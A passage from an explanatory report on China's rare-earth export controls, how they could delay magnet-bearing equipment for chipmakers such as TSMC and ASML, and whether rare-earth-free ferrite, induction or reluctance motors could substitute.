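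The companies that build magnets into their machines have given shorter horizons, and ASML has said the most. On 15 October 2025 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters, "We have inventory, we have alternatives." He did not say what the alternatives were, and he was more cautious about the next three years, saying it was important that the world could continue to trade. Dassen told Bloomberg that ASML and its supply chain had the materials they needed "for the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, also citing Bloomberg, wrote that ASML expected shipment delays of several weeks.

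A couple of months is much shorter than Hou's one to two years. The two men may have been talking about different things, which is another reason not to apply Hou's figure to magnets.

ASML's later statements are less reassuring and give little detail on stocks. In its *2025 Annual Report*, published in February 2026, the company wrote that the risk of raw materials becoming restricted or unavailable "is increasing", and mentioned Chinese controls on "certain minerals". It added that material shortages had disrupted some of its suppliers, but did not name the materials. Many of its parts have only one supplier, so one missing component can delay a whole machine.

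So far, ASML has kept delivering machines through eighteen months of licence rules. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This is good evidence that ASML can cope with the April 2025 controls as China has applied them, but weaker evidence that it could cope with a complete stop or with the suspended October 2025 controls.

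Other toolmakers have been less specific. Zuhair, for example, gives no stock figure for Tokyo Electron.

### What new motors would leave untouched

Even if TSMC replaced every motor in its fabs, it would still need yttrium to coat its etching chambers. The coating wears away, so a shortage would affect machines that are already running. China's April 2025 export controls cover yttrium metal, oxide, alloys and compounds, as well as the targets that some coating machines use to deposit it, according to *China suspends export controls*, a summary by the American law firm Pillsbury.

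Yttrium is easier to stockpile than motors because the quantities are small. If a chamber has half a square metre of coated surface and the coating is 0.2 millimetres thick, the coating has a volume of 100 cubic centimetres and weighs about half a kilogram. A company that recoats 1,000 such chambers a year needs half a tonne of oxide on the parts, and perhaps a tonne or more in total, because much of the sprayed powder misses. The chamber size and the number of chambers are again assumptions. A few pallets could hold two years' supply, which also makes Hou's estimate easier to believe for process materials. The specialist firm that does the coating is a more likely bottleneck, as it may have less money and storage space than its customers.

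On 24 July 2026 China barred its exporters from supplying 14 European companies with goods with both civilian and military uses, unless the exporters get special authorisation. The ban covers yttrium and permanent magnets, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026). One of the 14 is Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company that makes coating materials and precision parts and is an important supplier to ASML.

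People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Sindlhauser depends on China for rare earths and other critical minerals, and could go bankrupt within months if the ban stays in place, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU onderhandelt met China over ASML-toeleverancier* (2026). The European Union has been negotiating an exemption. In return, it would lift its restrictions on a Chinese company that it accuses of helping Russia's war effort. Lifting them would require every member state's consent, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*.

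This case is the clearest known example of Chinese restrictions threatening a company in the chip-equipment supply chain, though it does not prove a yttrium shortage, because the accounts do not single out yttrium. The company makes coatings, so a motor without rare earths would not help it.

Some process tools also use magnets outside their motors. In sputtering, a common way to deposit thin metal films, charged gas atoms knock metal off a target and onto the wafer. Magnets behind the target trap electrons near its surface, which makes the process much faster. Toolmakers commonly use neodymium magnets for this, and replacing a tool's motors would not eliminate them.

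### What a delay would mean for AI chips

TSMC took about 71% of the world's contract-chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce, and its share of the most advanced AI chips is even higher. A magnet shortage would first slow the growth in supply of those chips, since TSMC's existing fabs would keep making them until their spare parts ran out.

In January 2026, TSMC said it would invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. It has committed $165 billion in total to its Arizona site, but Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that the United States was unlikely to match the company's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)). ASML's sales in Taiwan, where TSMC is its largest customer, also point to rapid expansion there. They rose from about €4.3 billion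 in 2024 (15.4% of ASML's total sales) to about €8.3 billion in 2025 (25.5%).

Suppose missing motors delay a new fab by three months, and the fab would have processed 30,000 wafers a month, each yielding 40 working AI chips of the largest size. The delay would mean 3 × 30,000 × 40, or 3.6 million, fewer chips. The fab could not easily make them up later, because with chips this scarce it would be running at full capacity anyway. The true figure would be lower, because a real fab takes many months to reach full output and makes other products too.

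However, late motors delay a fab only if everything else is ready, and lithography machines are already scarce. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, Gore-Langton reported, but demand is growing faster than that, and the company has warned that it cannot keep up (Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026)). If a new fab has to wait until month 18 for its last lithography machine, overhead vehicles that arrive in month 15 instead of month 12 would delay its opening little, if at all. But every week that a magnet shortage at ASML added to the wait for that last machine could push back the opening of the fab.

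## What China's export controls cover, and how they have been used

If ASML or a maker of wafer-carrying vehicles runs short of magnets, the most likely cause is that Chinese officials have refused or not yet granted an export licence. China has two sets of rare-earth export controls. The April 2025 controls are in force and apply to certain magnets leaving China. The October 2025 controls would also cover some goods made in other countries, but Beijing has suspended them until 10 January 2027.

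### What needs a licence now

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued the April controls on 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping new tariffs, and they took effect at once. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) lists seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Exporters need a licence to ship the metal, various alloys, the oxide and other compounds of each element to any country. They also need one for samarium-cobalt magnets and for neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, though neodymium itself is not on the list.

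SMM's *Update on Export Control of Rare Earth Permanent Magnets and Magnetic Materials* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a magnet industry chamber in Ningbo, a centre of Chinese magnet making, relayed an official answer that put the threshold for controlling a magnet at 0.1% dysprosium. Even the newer heat-resistant magnets, which need less dysprosium, usually contain several times that much, so a magnet maker cannot avoid the rule by using slightly less.

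Exporters need a licence for a controlled magnet, even one that has only been cut into a ring or a tile, but not for a motor or a loudspeaker built around it. The ministry explained this on 21 April 2025 in answers to exporters' questions, which SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025) summarises. In a later set of answers, it extended the exemption to rotors and stators, the turning and fixed halves of a motor, and to sensors with magnets moulded into them. The exemption also covers phone cases with magnets.

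These answers are guidance, and the ministry wrote only that such parts "generally" fall outside the rule, so it can still make exceptions. Exporters have not always relied on the answers. In June 2025 JL MAG, one of the world's largest magnet makers, said its new licences covered motor rotors as well as magnets, according to The Standard's *China rare earths magnets maker says it has received export licences*. It may have applied before the ministry published its answer about rotors, or it may have sought an unnecessary licence to avoid having a shipment held at the port.

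The exemption favours Chinese motor makers. A Japanese company that buys a bare magnet with dysprosium from China has to wait for a licence, while a Chinese company can put the same magnet in a motor and export the motor without one. A fab could avoid the current licence rule by buying complete motors from China, but that would make it more dependent on China.

The same guidance partly reduces the risk for the yttrium coatings in etching machines. According to CISTEC's *中国商務部による希土類関連品目等の両用品目に関するQAについて* (2025), a translation and commentary by a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, the ministry exempted several ceramic materials, including powders for thermal spraying, a common way to apply such coatings. But it counted a slurry with 12% yttrium oxide as controlled. A coating firm may therefore need no licence to buy a finished ceramic powder, though it does need one to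 buy yttrium oxide. It is less clear how a customs officer would treat a spraying powder made almost entirely of yttrium oxide.

### How an exporter gets a licence

The Chinese seller applies to the commerce ministry for a licence, but the buyer has to supply much of the paperwork. The ministry requires an original certificate stating who will use the goods and for what, signed by hand and stamped by the end user. These instructions come from guidance for graphite exporters, translated by CISTEC. Graphite exporters apply for the same kind of licence, which covers dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The stated use has to be specific, such as "engine gaskets" rather than the name of an industry, and the Chinese and English descriptions have to match exactly. If a trading company stands between the importer and the end user, the applicant has to explain that company's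 role or supply the contracts. A seller who wants to ship more than before can justify the quantity with the customer's past orders and scale of production.

Chinese regulations give the ministry 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on a licence application. The exporter must have the licence before declaring the goods to customs, because a licence obtained afterwards does not make the shipment legal. Exporters can ask the ministry whether a product is controlled, but they cannot use the reply in place of a licence. At the port, they must declare whether the goods are controlled. If customs officers doubt the declaration, they hold the goods until they have an answer, which can delay even magnets that need no licence.

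The certificate may also require a motor maker that supplies the chip industry to tell a Chinese supplier, and through it the Chinese government, which customers its motors are for. A buyer that orders magnets before knowing where each motor will go may find the certificate hard to complete.

China introduced general licences in December 2025. Each runs for a year and covers exports to a named customer, so a company that orders magnets every month needs one approval a year instead of twelve. The first went to JL MAG, Ningbo Yunsheng and Beijing Zhong Ke San Huan on 2 December, and JL MAG could use them for nearly all its customers, according to Tom's Hardware. *Another Chinese rare earth producer gets streamlined licence for magnet exports* reports that Ningbo Jintian Copper received one soon afterwards.

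According to a US government fact sheet quoted by Pillsbury, the deal behind these licences meant they were for the benefit of American end users and "their suppliers around the world". TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and other American companies, so it could argue that it is one of those suppliers. But a Chinese official reviewing an application has no obligation to follow an American fact sheet. The licences also expire, and if the first ones ran for exactly a year, they came up for renewal in the first days of December 2026.

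### The suspended October package

The October 2025 controls consist of six announcements. Pillsbury summarises what each would cover:

| Announcement | What would need a licence |
|---|---|
| 55 | Certain synthetic diamond powders, cutting and grinding tools, and equipment for making diamond |
| 56 | Equipment and raw materials for producing rare earths, such as furnaces, presses and the chemicals that separate the elements |
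| 57 | Five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium |
| 58 | Certain lithium batteries, battery materials and the equipment and know-how to make them |
| 61 | Certain magnets, magnet-containing parts and coating targets that companies outside China export |
| 62 | Technology for mining, separating and recycling rare earths and for making magnets |

Announcement 61 matters most to a fab in Taiwan. It would require companies outside China to ask Beijing for permission before exporting certain goods. It covers samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with terbium or dysprosium, and "parts, components, and modules" that contain them, if controlled Chinese materials make up at least 0.1% of the item's value. This threshold compares the price of the rare earths with the price of the finished item, unlike the 0.1% threshold in the April rule.

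An exporter could also need a licence because of how a magnet was made. Pillsbury reads the announcement as covering listed goods produced abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet making. On that reading, even a magnet made with Australian metal might need a licence. CSET's English translation seems to require Chinese rare earths as well as the technology, but CISTEC's Japanese version matches Pillsbury's reading.

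The ministry would decide each application individually if the goods are for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 layers or more. It would do the same for goods used to make the production equipment, testing equipment and materials for those chips. The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of chip technology, and a smaller number means a newer one. TSMC's AI chips are several generations newer than 14 nanometres. Individual review is milder than the treatment of foreign military users, whose applications the ministry would in principle refuse, but it gives a chipmaker no presumption of approval.

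Only part of the package took effect, and only briefly. The clause on goods made abroad with Chinese materials was due to start on 1 December 2025. But on 7 November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in South Korea, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended all six announcements until 10 November 2026. On 9 November 2026, the ministry extended the suspension by two months without giving other details, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the same six announcements and notes that there is no gap between the two suspensions.

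The extension came before another expected meeting between Trump and Xi, at a summit in Shenzhen later in November. As of 1 December, the deadline was still 10 January and the April controls were still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The ministry has suspended the rules but not repealed them, so they would apparently take effect again on 11 January unless there is a new decision.

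Two weeks later, on 24 November, China made a similar announcement, extending its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). These materials are not rare earths, and the ban covers only American buyers. A separate ban on dual-use exports to the American military remains in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Neither measure affects whether a motor can be shipped to a fab in Taiwan.

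### Four shipments under the rules

The table applies both sets of controls to four shipments, all of them civilian:

| Shipment | Chinese licence needed now? | If the suspension lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neodymium magnet without heavy rare earths | No | Still no, unless it contains one of the newly controlled elements, such as holmium |
| Chinese neodymium magnet with dysprosium | Yes, when it leaves China | Yes, and possibly another if the buyer sends it on to a third country |
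| Japanese motor with a Chinese magnet, sent to Taiwan | Not for the motor; the magnet needed one earlier if it contained dysprosium | Probably, if the magnet contains dysprosium and passes the 0.1% test |
| Finished robot sent to Taiwan | No | Unclear for a robot made in Japan; probably no for one sent directly from China |

Some Chinese producers use holmium in the plainest magnets as a cheaper partial substitute for dysprosium. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第57号* (2025) lists permanent magnets containing holmium among the newly controlled goods. A buyer who had chosen such a magnet partly to avoid the April rule would still need a licence.

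For the Japanese motor, the result depends on its price. If a motor contains magnets of mass m, of which a fraction d is dysprosium at a price p per kilogram, and the motor is worth V, the controlled share of its value is

share = (m × d × p) / V

Suppose the motor has 200 grams of magnets containing 3% dysprosium, and dysprosium costs $500 a kilogram. The motor's 6 grams of dysprosium are then worth $3. If the whole motor costs $600, the share is 0.5%, five times the 0.1% threshold. A dollar's worth of controlled material is enough to bring an item worth up to $1,000 under the controls, so most motors with dysprosium magnets would be covered. The prices are assumptions, and the announcement does not specify whether to use the Chinese price of dysprosium or the often much higher price elsewhere.

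A $60,000 robot with four of these motors would contain $12 worth of dysprosium, or 0.02% of the robot's value, which is well below the threshold. A wafer-carrying vehicle with two kilograms of the same magnets would contain $30 worth, so it would reach the threshold only if it cost $30,000 or less. A shortage could raise that limit, to $90,000 if the price of dysprosium tripled.

The robot might also fall outside Announcement 61 because it is a finished machine, not a part, component or module. In an October 2025 briefing, CISTEC found it unclear whether the April rule's exemption for motors would carry over, and warned that even highly processed goods could need a licence. A form attached to the announcement appears to apply the 0.1% test to each item "that can be used independently". The test would then probably apply to the robot as a whole, but to a spare motor separately if it were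 shipped on its own. A fab might therefore find it easier to import a new robot than a motor to repair an old one.

The rule's wording is also ambiguous about Taiwan. According to a translator's note from CSET, the Chinese word for "foreign" in the announcement means outside mainland China and includes Taiwan, so a Taiwanese company would count as a foreign exporter. But the rule covers exports to countries or regions "outside of China", and Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so a lawyer could argue that a shipment from Japan to Taiwan needs no licence. An exporter would be unwise to rely on this argument, because China's customs service treats trade with Taiwan much like trade with other places outside the mainland.

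Even when no licence is required, the October rules would make companies that pass on covered goods declare to the next buyer how much of the item's value comes from controlled Chinese materials. The robot maker would need that figure from its motor maker, which would need it from its magnet maker.

### The shortage of 2025

China has never fully applied the rules on foreign-made goods, so evidence of how it uses its controls comes mainly from the April licence requirement and later measures against particular countries and companies.

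In 2025 the new requirement quickly reduced exports worldwide. China's magnet exports in April were 54% lower by value than a year earlier, and licence applications had piled up by June, according to Mining Weekly (2025). In May, Chinese customs recorded exports of about 1,240 tonnes, roughly three-quarters less than in May 2024. Ford stopped production of one model in Chicago for a week, Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers closed lines. By early June, European suppliers had received licences for only about a quarter of their applications.

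Many neodymium magnets contain no controlled elements and needed no licence, yet total magnet exports fell by three-quarters. Officials probably held up exempt magnets too, or sellers stopped shipping until they were sure of the rules. Specifying magnets without dysprosium would therefore protect a company less than the written rules suggest if China suddenly tightened its controls.

The shortage eased fairly quickly. Some suppliers to American companies had six-month licences by early June, and after American and Chinese negotiators met in London that month, JL MAG said the ministry was approving its applications "in succession". Monthly exports passed 6,000 tonnes by August. The United States had meanwhile stopped some sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted those restrictions in July. The Chinese government learned that it could get the American government's attention within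 weeks, but also that the United States could withhold products in return.

This episode is a poor guide to what a deliberate attack on one industry would look like. The licence rule applied everywhere, and the ministry was handling many applications with a new system, so some of the delay may have been administrative. Japan's experience in 2026 is more useful because Beijing singled it out over a political dispute about Taiwan.

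### Japan in 2026

On 7 November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships and force could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Japanese law allows the country to use force to help an ally in such a situation, even if Japan itself has not been attacked. Beijing demanded that she withdraw the remark, and she refused. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood.

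On 6 January 2026 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users or for military purposes, and to anyone else if the exports would help strengthen Japan's military. It also threatened to hold companies in other countries responsible if they passed on Chinese goods in breach of the ban. Dysprosium, terbium and the magnets that contain them are dual-use goods under the April rule. The ministry said civilian users would not be affected.

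The last part of the ban is broad enough to cover much civilian industry. Several large Japanese companies make both military and civilian products, and a motor maker may have a customer that also supplies the armed forces. Officials can cite such a connection to refuse a licence, or treat the same order as civilian and grant it. In February the ministry also placed 20 Japanese organisations on a list that bars them from receiving Chinese dual-use goods, and 20 others on a watch list for closer checks.

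The trade figures fit poorly with the assurance to civilian buyers. China exported 111 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to Japan in July 2026, down 52.2% from about 232 tonnes in July 2025. Supplies of dysprosium and terbium, which Japan's own magnet makers need for heat-resistant grades, reportedly stopped.

The magnet figure combines all grades, so it does not show whether China blocked some or slowed them all. Suppose half of the 232 tonnes had contained dysprosium or terbium. If China then refused every licence for those magnets but let all others through, Japan would receive 116 tonnes, close to the actual amount. The total would be the same if China had cut shipments of every grade by half. Refusing the licences would be an almost complete embargo on the magnets that work in hot motors, whereas a buyer with some stocks could manage for longer under a general slowdown. Japanese companies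 may also have bought less in July because they had built up stocks earlier, and shipments in a single month can vary a good deal.

Both sets of figures for dysprosium are compatible with a near-complete stop in China's shipments to Japan after the first weeks of 2026, even though Japan still imported some. Global Times reported in August that Japan's imports of raw dysprosium had fallen by 82% in the first half of the year. If Japan normally imports about the same amount every month, the remaining 18% is a little over one month's supply (0.18 × 6 = 1.08). Cargoes that left China before the ban and arrived in January could account for much of that. Some could also have come from refineries outside China, since Japan's total includes every supplier, while Chinese customs count only what leaves China.

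Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presented the fall as evidence of Japan's reliance on China. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement that the measure is narrow and targets military users, because military demand alone would not easily explain an 82% drop in imports of a material with many civilian uses.

China did something similar in September 2010. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim, rare-earth shipments to Japan stalled for about two months. Beijing denied imposing an embargo. In both cases, officials said ordinary trade could continue, but much less material arrived, so Japanese buyers have good reason to track actual shipments rather than rely on official statements.

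The restrictions on Japan could also affect TSMC, because many of the main makers of factory-automation equipment, including Murata Machinery, Daifuku, Rorze and Yaskawa, are Japanese. If their motor suppliers cannot get dysprosium or heat-resistant magnets, TSMC may have to wait for equipment even though no Chinese rule mentions the company. How serious this is depends on which magnets those motors contain.

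### Would Beijing do the same to a chipmaker?

China has already restricted exports to Taiwanese companies, though the best-known case involved the defence industry. In July 2025 the commerce ministry barred eight Taiwanese organisations from receiving dual-use goods, including an aircraft maker, a state weapons institute and several shipbuilders. A few weeks earlier, Taiwan had put the Chinese technology company Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its own export-control list. A measure against TSMC would have been an obvious response, but Beijing chose other targets.

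China was similarly cautious in its earlier trade measures. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, China stopped exporting natural sand to Taiwan and stopped importing some Taiwanese fruit and fish. It kept importing Taiwanese chips. China could easily replace Taiwanese citrus fruit, but it imported about $386 billion worth of chips in 2024, and Taiwan was its largest supplier.

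This reason for restraint is weaker for TSMC's newest fabs than for the rest of the company. For years, American rules have kept China from buying many of the most advanced AI chips that TSMC makes. A delay at a fab that makes those chips would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, and might help China's chipmakers catch up. But phones and computers assembled in China use advanced TSMC chips too, so a broad disruption would still hurt China. China cannot easily aim a magnet ban at one kind of chip, because fabs of different generations use similar vehicles and robots.

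China also needs Japanese factory equipment. It bought more chipmaking machinery than any other country in 2024, and its new fabs need vehicles, robots and process tools. If Japanese suppliers ran out of motors, Chinese fabs could face delays along with TSMC, unless Beijing made magnet licences conditional on deliveries to Chinese customers. The end-user certificates would give Beijing much of the information it needed to do that.

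The truce with Washington gives China another reason to leave TSMC alone, at least for now. Cutting off the company that makes Nvidia's chips would probably end the truce, and the United States showed in 2025 that it was willing to withhold chip-design software. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times that the November extension for gallium and germanium showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". But two months is a short time for TSMC, which needs years to build a fab.

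The truce has not prevented smaller disputes. On 5 August 2026 China announced countermeasures against American restrictions on Chinese electronics and on companies that Washington accuses of using forced labour, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). It tightened exports of drone-related dual-use goods to the United States, penalised seven American companies and opened a national-security investigation that could affect imported printers and copiers. Three months later it nevertheless extended the suspension of the October rare-earth package. Beijing evidently thinks it can penalise chosen targets without abandoning the wider agreement. The July ban on sales to 14 European companies fits this pattern, since it affected the chip industry through a small, little-known company, ASML's supplier Sindlhauser.

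China's treatment of Japan is the best argument against relying on Beijing's self-interest. China trades extensively with Japan and buys chip equipment and materials from it, yet it restricted rare-earth exports to Japan over a statement about Taiwan. A dispute with Taiwan's own government could give it a stronger political motive. The comparison has limits, because Japan was not the subject of a truce with Washington, and shortages at Japanese companies put less immediate pressure on American AI firms than a stoppage at TSMC would.

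An open ban on TSMC therefore looks unlikely while the truce lasts, but slower licences for its suppliers are more plausible. Delays would have fewer drawbacks for Beijing, and the ministry could describe each one as an ordinary request for more documents. TSMC might notice only that vehicles from Kyoto or Osaka were arriving late. It would then have to find out whether the cause was a licence, a busy factory or a supplier that had underestimated demand, and even the motor maker might not know how long the ministry intended to take.

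## Whether motors without rare earths can do the work

A motor without rare earths needs no licence under either set of Chinese rare-earth rules, but it has to produce the same force without the strongest magnets. For most machines that carry wafers, this means using a larger, heavier or hotter motor, and companies already sell several suitable kinds. For the stage that positions a wafer during printing, the added size, weight or heat may be too much.

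### What a weaker magnet costs

In a rotating motor, magnetic forces pull sideways on the surface of the rotor, the part that turns. Engineers call the pull on each square metre the shear stress. Kirtley (2003), in *Electromagnetic Forces*, a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), derives the motor's torque, or turning force, from it:

T = 2 × V × τ

where T is the torque in newton-metres, V the volume of the rotor in cubic metres and τ the shear stress in pascals. The stress is in turn

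τ = B × K

where B is the magnetic field in the gap between the rotor and the fixed coils, in tesla, and K is the current in the coils for each metre around the gap, in amperes per metre. Both rise and fall around the gap, so the formula uses effective (root-mean-square) values. It also assumes that their peaks line up perfectly, which makes the result slightly optimistic. In practice, according to Kirtley, the stress ranges from a few kilopascals in small motors to about 100 in very large, well-cooled ones.

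Cooling accounts for much of that range. Binder's slides from the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Permanentmagnet-Synchron-Maschinen*, give data for several permanent-magnet motors. One is an enclosed servo motor, whose controller constantly corrects its position or speed. It has a gap field of 0.65 tesla and produces 40.5 newton-metres from about 3.3 litres of rotor, or 6 kilopascals. A water-cooled motor with a field of 0.8 tesla produces 737 newton-metres from about 12.3 litres, or 30 kilopascals. Its field is only a quarter stronger, but the water lets it carry four times the current per metre. A designer can therefore make up for a weak magnet where there is room for water pipes, as there is in a pump bolted to the floor but not in a vehicle on a ceiling rail.

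Suppose a designer replaces the neodymium magnets on a rotor's surface with ferrite ones, and the gap field drops from 0.8 to 0.35 tesla. With the same current per metre, the rotor needs about 2.3 times the volume (0.8 / 0.35) to produce the same torque. If the rotor must stay the same size, the coils need about 2.3 times the current and produce about 5.2 times the heat, because heat grows with the square of the current.

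A bigger rotor is also harder to speed up and stop. Making it 2.3 times as long multiplies its inertia by 2.3. Enlarging it equally in every direction to the same volume multiplies the inertia by about four, because more of the metal is far from the axis. The extra inertia matters little in a fan that runs all day at one speed, but it matters in a robot that starts and stops every few seconds.

### What ferrite can supply

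The 0.35 tesla in the example is close to the best that ferrite can do on the surface of a rotor. A magnet's remanence is the residual field mentioned earlier, and its coercive field is the opposing field that cancels this out. Binder compares the magnet volumes needed for the same flux (the total amount of field) and the same resistance to demagnetisation:

| Magnet | Remanence (tesla) | Coercive field (kiloamperes per metre) | Volume needed, strongest neodymium = 1 |
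|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium, stronger grade | 1.4 | 1,100 | 1 |
| Neodymium, weaker grade | 1.2 | 900 | 1.4 |
| Samarium-cobalt | 0.95 | 710 | 2.4 |
| Barium ferrite | 0.4 | 270 | 14 |
| Ferrite powder in rubber | 0.24 | 175 | 37 |

A thicker magnet helps only up to a point. For a magnet on the rotor's surface, the gap field is roughly

B = Br / (1 + g / h)

where Br is the remanence, g the width of the gap and h the thickness of the magnet. Across a one-millimetre gap, a neodymium magnet with a remanence of 1.3 tesla needs to be only 1.6 millimetres thick to give 0.8 tesla. A ferrite magnet needs 7 millimetres to give 0.35. Doubling that to 14 millimetres adds only about 0.02 tesla, and no thickness will take it past 0.4.

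Better ferrite is unlikely to change this much, judging by its energy product, which measures a magnet's useful field for its volume. *Permanent magnets based on hard ferrite ceramics* (Granados-Miralles, Saura-Múzquiz and Andersen, 2023) gives 33 to 42 kilojoules per cubic metre for mass-produced ferrite whose grains all point the same way. The theoretical limit is 45. The best rare-earth magnets in practical use reach about 350, according to *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025).

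A buyer who wants no rare earths at all also has to check the grade of ferrite. Some commercial grades reach 44 kilojoules because their makers add elements such as lanthanum, which is a rare earth, or cobalt, as Granados-Miralles and colleagues note. Lanthanum is on neither of China's two lists of controlled elements, so a motor with these magnets would avoid today's licence requirements but fail the strict test in TSMC's reported question. Leaving out the lanthanum lowers the energy product by only about 5%.

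One advantage of ferrite over neodymium is that it becomes harder to demagnetise as it warms up, so it needs no dysprosium in a hot motor. It is easier to demagnetise in the cold, but that is rarely a problem in a fab that stays at about 22 °C all year.

### Concentrating the field

Designers can recover part of the loss by moving the magnets inside the rotor. In a common layout, flat magnets are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, with steel wedges between them. Each wedge collects flux from the magnets on both sides and delivers it to a narrower strip of the gap, so the field there can be stronger than in the magnets.

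For example, a rotor 100 millimetres across could have eight ferrite spokes, each 30 millimetres deep and 12 thick. Each wedge receives flux through two magnet faces, 60 millimetres in all, and passes it to about 39 millimetres of the rim. With a 0.7-millimetre gap, the field inside the ferrite is about 0.34 tesla, and the field in the gap is 0.34 × 60 / 39, or 0.52 tesla. The rotor then needs about 1.5 times the volume of the rotor in the 0.8-tesla motor, instead of 2.3 times. If it has to stay the same size, the coils produce 2.4 times the heat, instead of 5.2 times.

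A real rotor does somewhat worse because steel bridges have to hold the wedges and magnets together. According to a later chapter of the MIT notes, the steel tends to short-circuit the magnets by giving the flux an easy way back without crossing the gap. The bridges therefore have to be thin enough to fill up with flux and carry no more. But thin bridges are weak, which limits how fast the rotor can spin before it breaks apart.

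Ferrite servo motors are ordinary commercial products. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, sells its αi servo motors in a ferrite version and a stronger neodymium one. The Swiss company ABB sells a range of ferrite motors, and says in *BSM B-Series* that they are comparable in precision to motors with rare-earth magnets and have very low cogging. Cogging is jerky motion that occurs because the rotor's magnets tend to settle opposite particular teeth of the stator, the fixed part of the motor. The claim of low cogging is plausible because weaker magnets pull less strongly on the teeth, but it comes from the seller.

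ABB's *AC Brushless Servo BSM motors* lists torques from 1.63 to 20 newton-metres and rotor inertias from 3.5 to 75 kilogram-square-centimetres. If the largest torque and the largest inertia belong to the same motor, it could accelerate its own rotor from rest to 3,000 revolutions a minute in about 0.12 seconds, so the motor itself is not sluggish. It would take longer in a vehicle or robot, where it also has a load to move.

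### Motors with no permanent magnet

The induction motor is the oldest alternative and, in Kirtley's view, perhaps the most common electric motor. Its coils make a rotating magnetic field, which drives currents through metal bars in the rotor. The field pushes on these currents, as a magnetic field does on the current in any wire, and this turns the rotor. The rotor has to turn slightly more slowly than the field, because if the two moved together, the currents would stop.

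This difference in speed heats the rotor. The heat in watts is the torque in newton-metres multiplied by the difference in speed in radians per second, even when the rotor stands still. If a hoist motor holds a carrier still in the air with a torque of 4 newton-metres while its field moves 5 radians per second relative to the rotor, the rotor produces 20 watts of heat. A mechanical brake can take over during a long stop, but not during the last slow centimetres of a descent. The controller also has to estimate where the rotor's magnetic field is, and the estimate drifts as the bars warm up and their resistance changes. Modern drives correct for this well at normal running speeds, but very slow, precise motion is more difficult.

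Reluctance motors need neither magnets nor currents in the rotor. Their force comes from the tendency of steel to move to where it gives the magnetic flux an easier path. Kirtley derives the force as

F = ½ × i² × dL/dx

where i is the current in the coil and dL/dx is how quickly the coil's inductance (the flux it makes per ampere) changes as the steel moves. Because the current is squared, doubling it produces four times the force, until the steel is nearly full of flux. But reversing the current does not reverse the force. A reluctance motor can only pull, and to go the other way it has to energise a different coil.

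The rotor of a synchronous reluctance motor has curved slots that let magnetic flux pass easily along one axis and poorly across it, so the rotor turns smoothly with the rotating field. It stays cooler than an induction motor's rotor, but the coils draw extra current to magnetise the steel, so the drive electronics have to be larger. Manufacturers have sold these motors for pumps and fans for more than a decade. Some designs put a little ferrite in the slots, which raises the torque and reduces the extra current.

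A switched reluctance motor is simpler and rougher. Its rotor is a toothed piece of steel, and the controller energises the coils one after another so that each pulls the next tooth into line. The torque arrives in pulses, and the coils also pull hard on the stator, which makes it flex and hum. *Connected C-Core Hybrid SRMs for EV Applications* (2025) compares several designs for electric vehicles at the same overall size and current:

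| Motor (307 millilitres, 8 amperes) | Volume of magnets (millilitres) | Torque per litre of motor (newton-metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched reluctance, 8 stator and 4 rotor teeth | 0 | 7.2 |
| Switched reluctance, 12 stator and 8 rotor teeth | 0 | 9.7 |
| Flux-switching motor, magnets in the stator | 33 | 9.4 |
| New hybrid of reluctance motor and magnets | 9 | 14.8 |

The researchers built prototypes of their hybrid, and the measured torque closely matched their simulations. Surprisingly, the better magnet-free motor slightly outperformed the one with 33 millilitres of magnets, so adding magnets doesn't guarantee a stronger motor. But all the torques are static, and static tests are a poor guide to vibration. The motors can also produce different amounts of heat at the same current, because their coils have different resistances.

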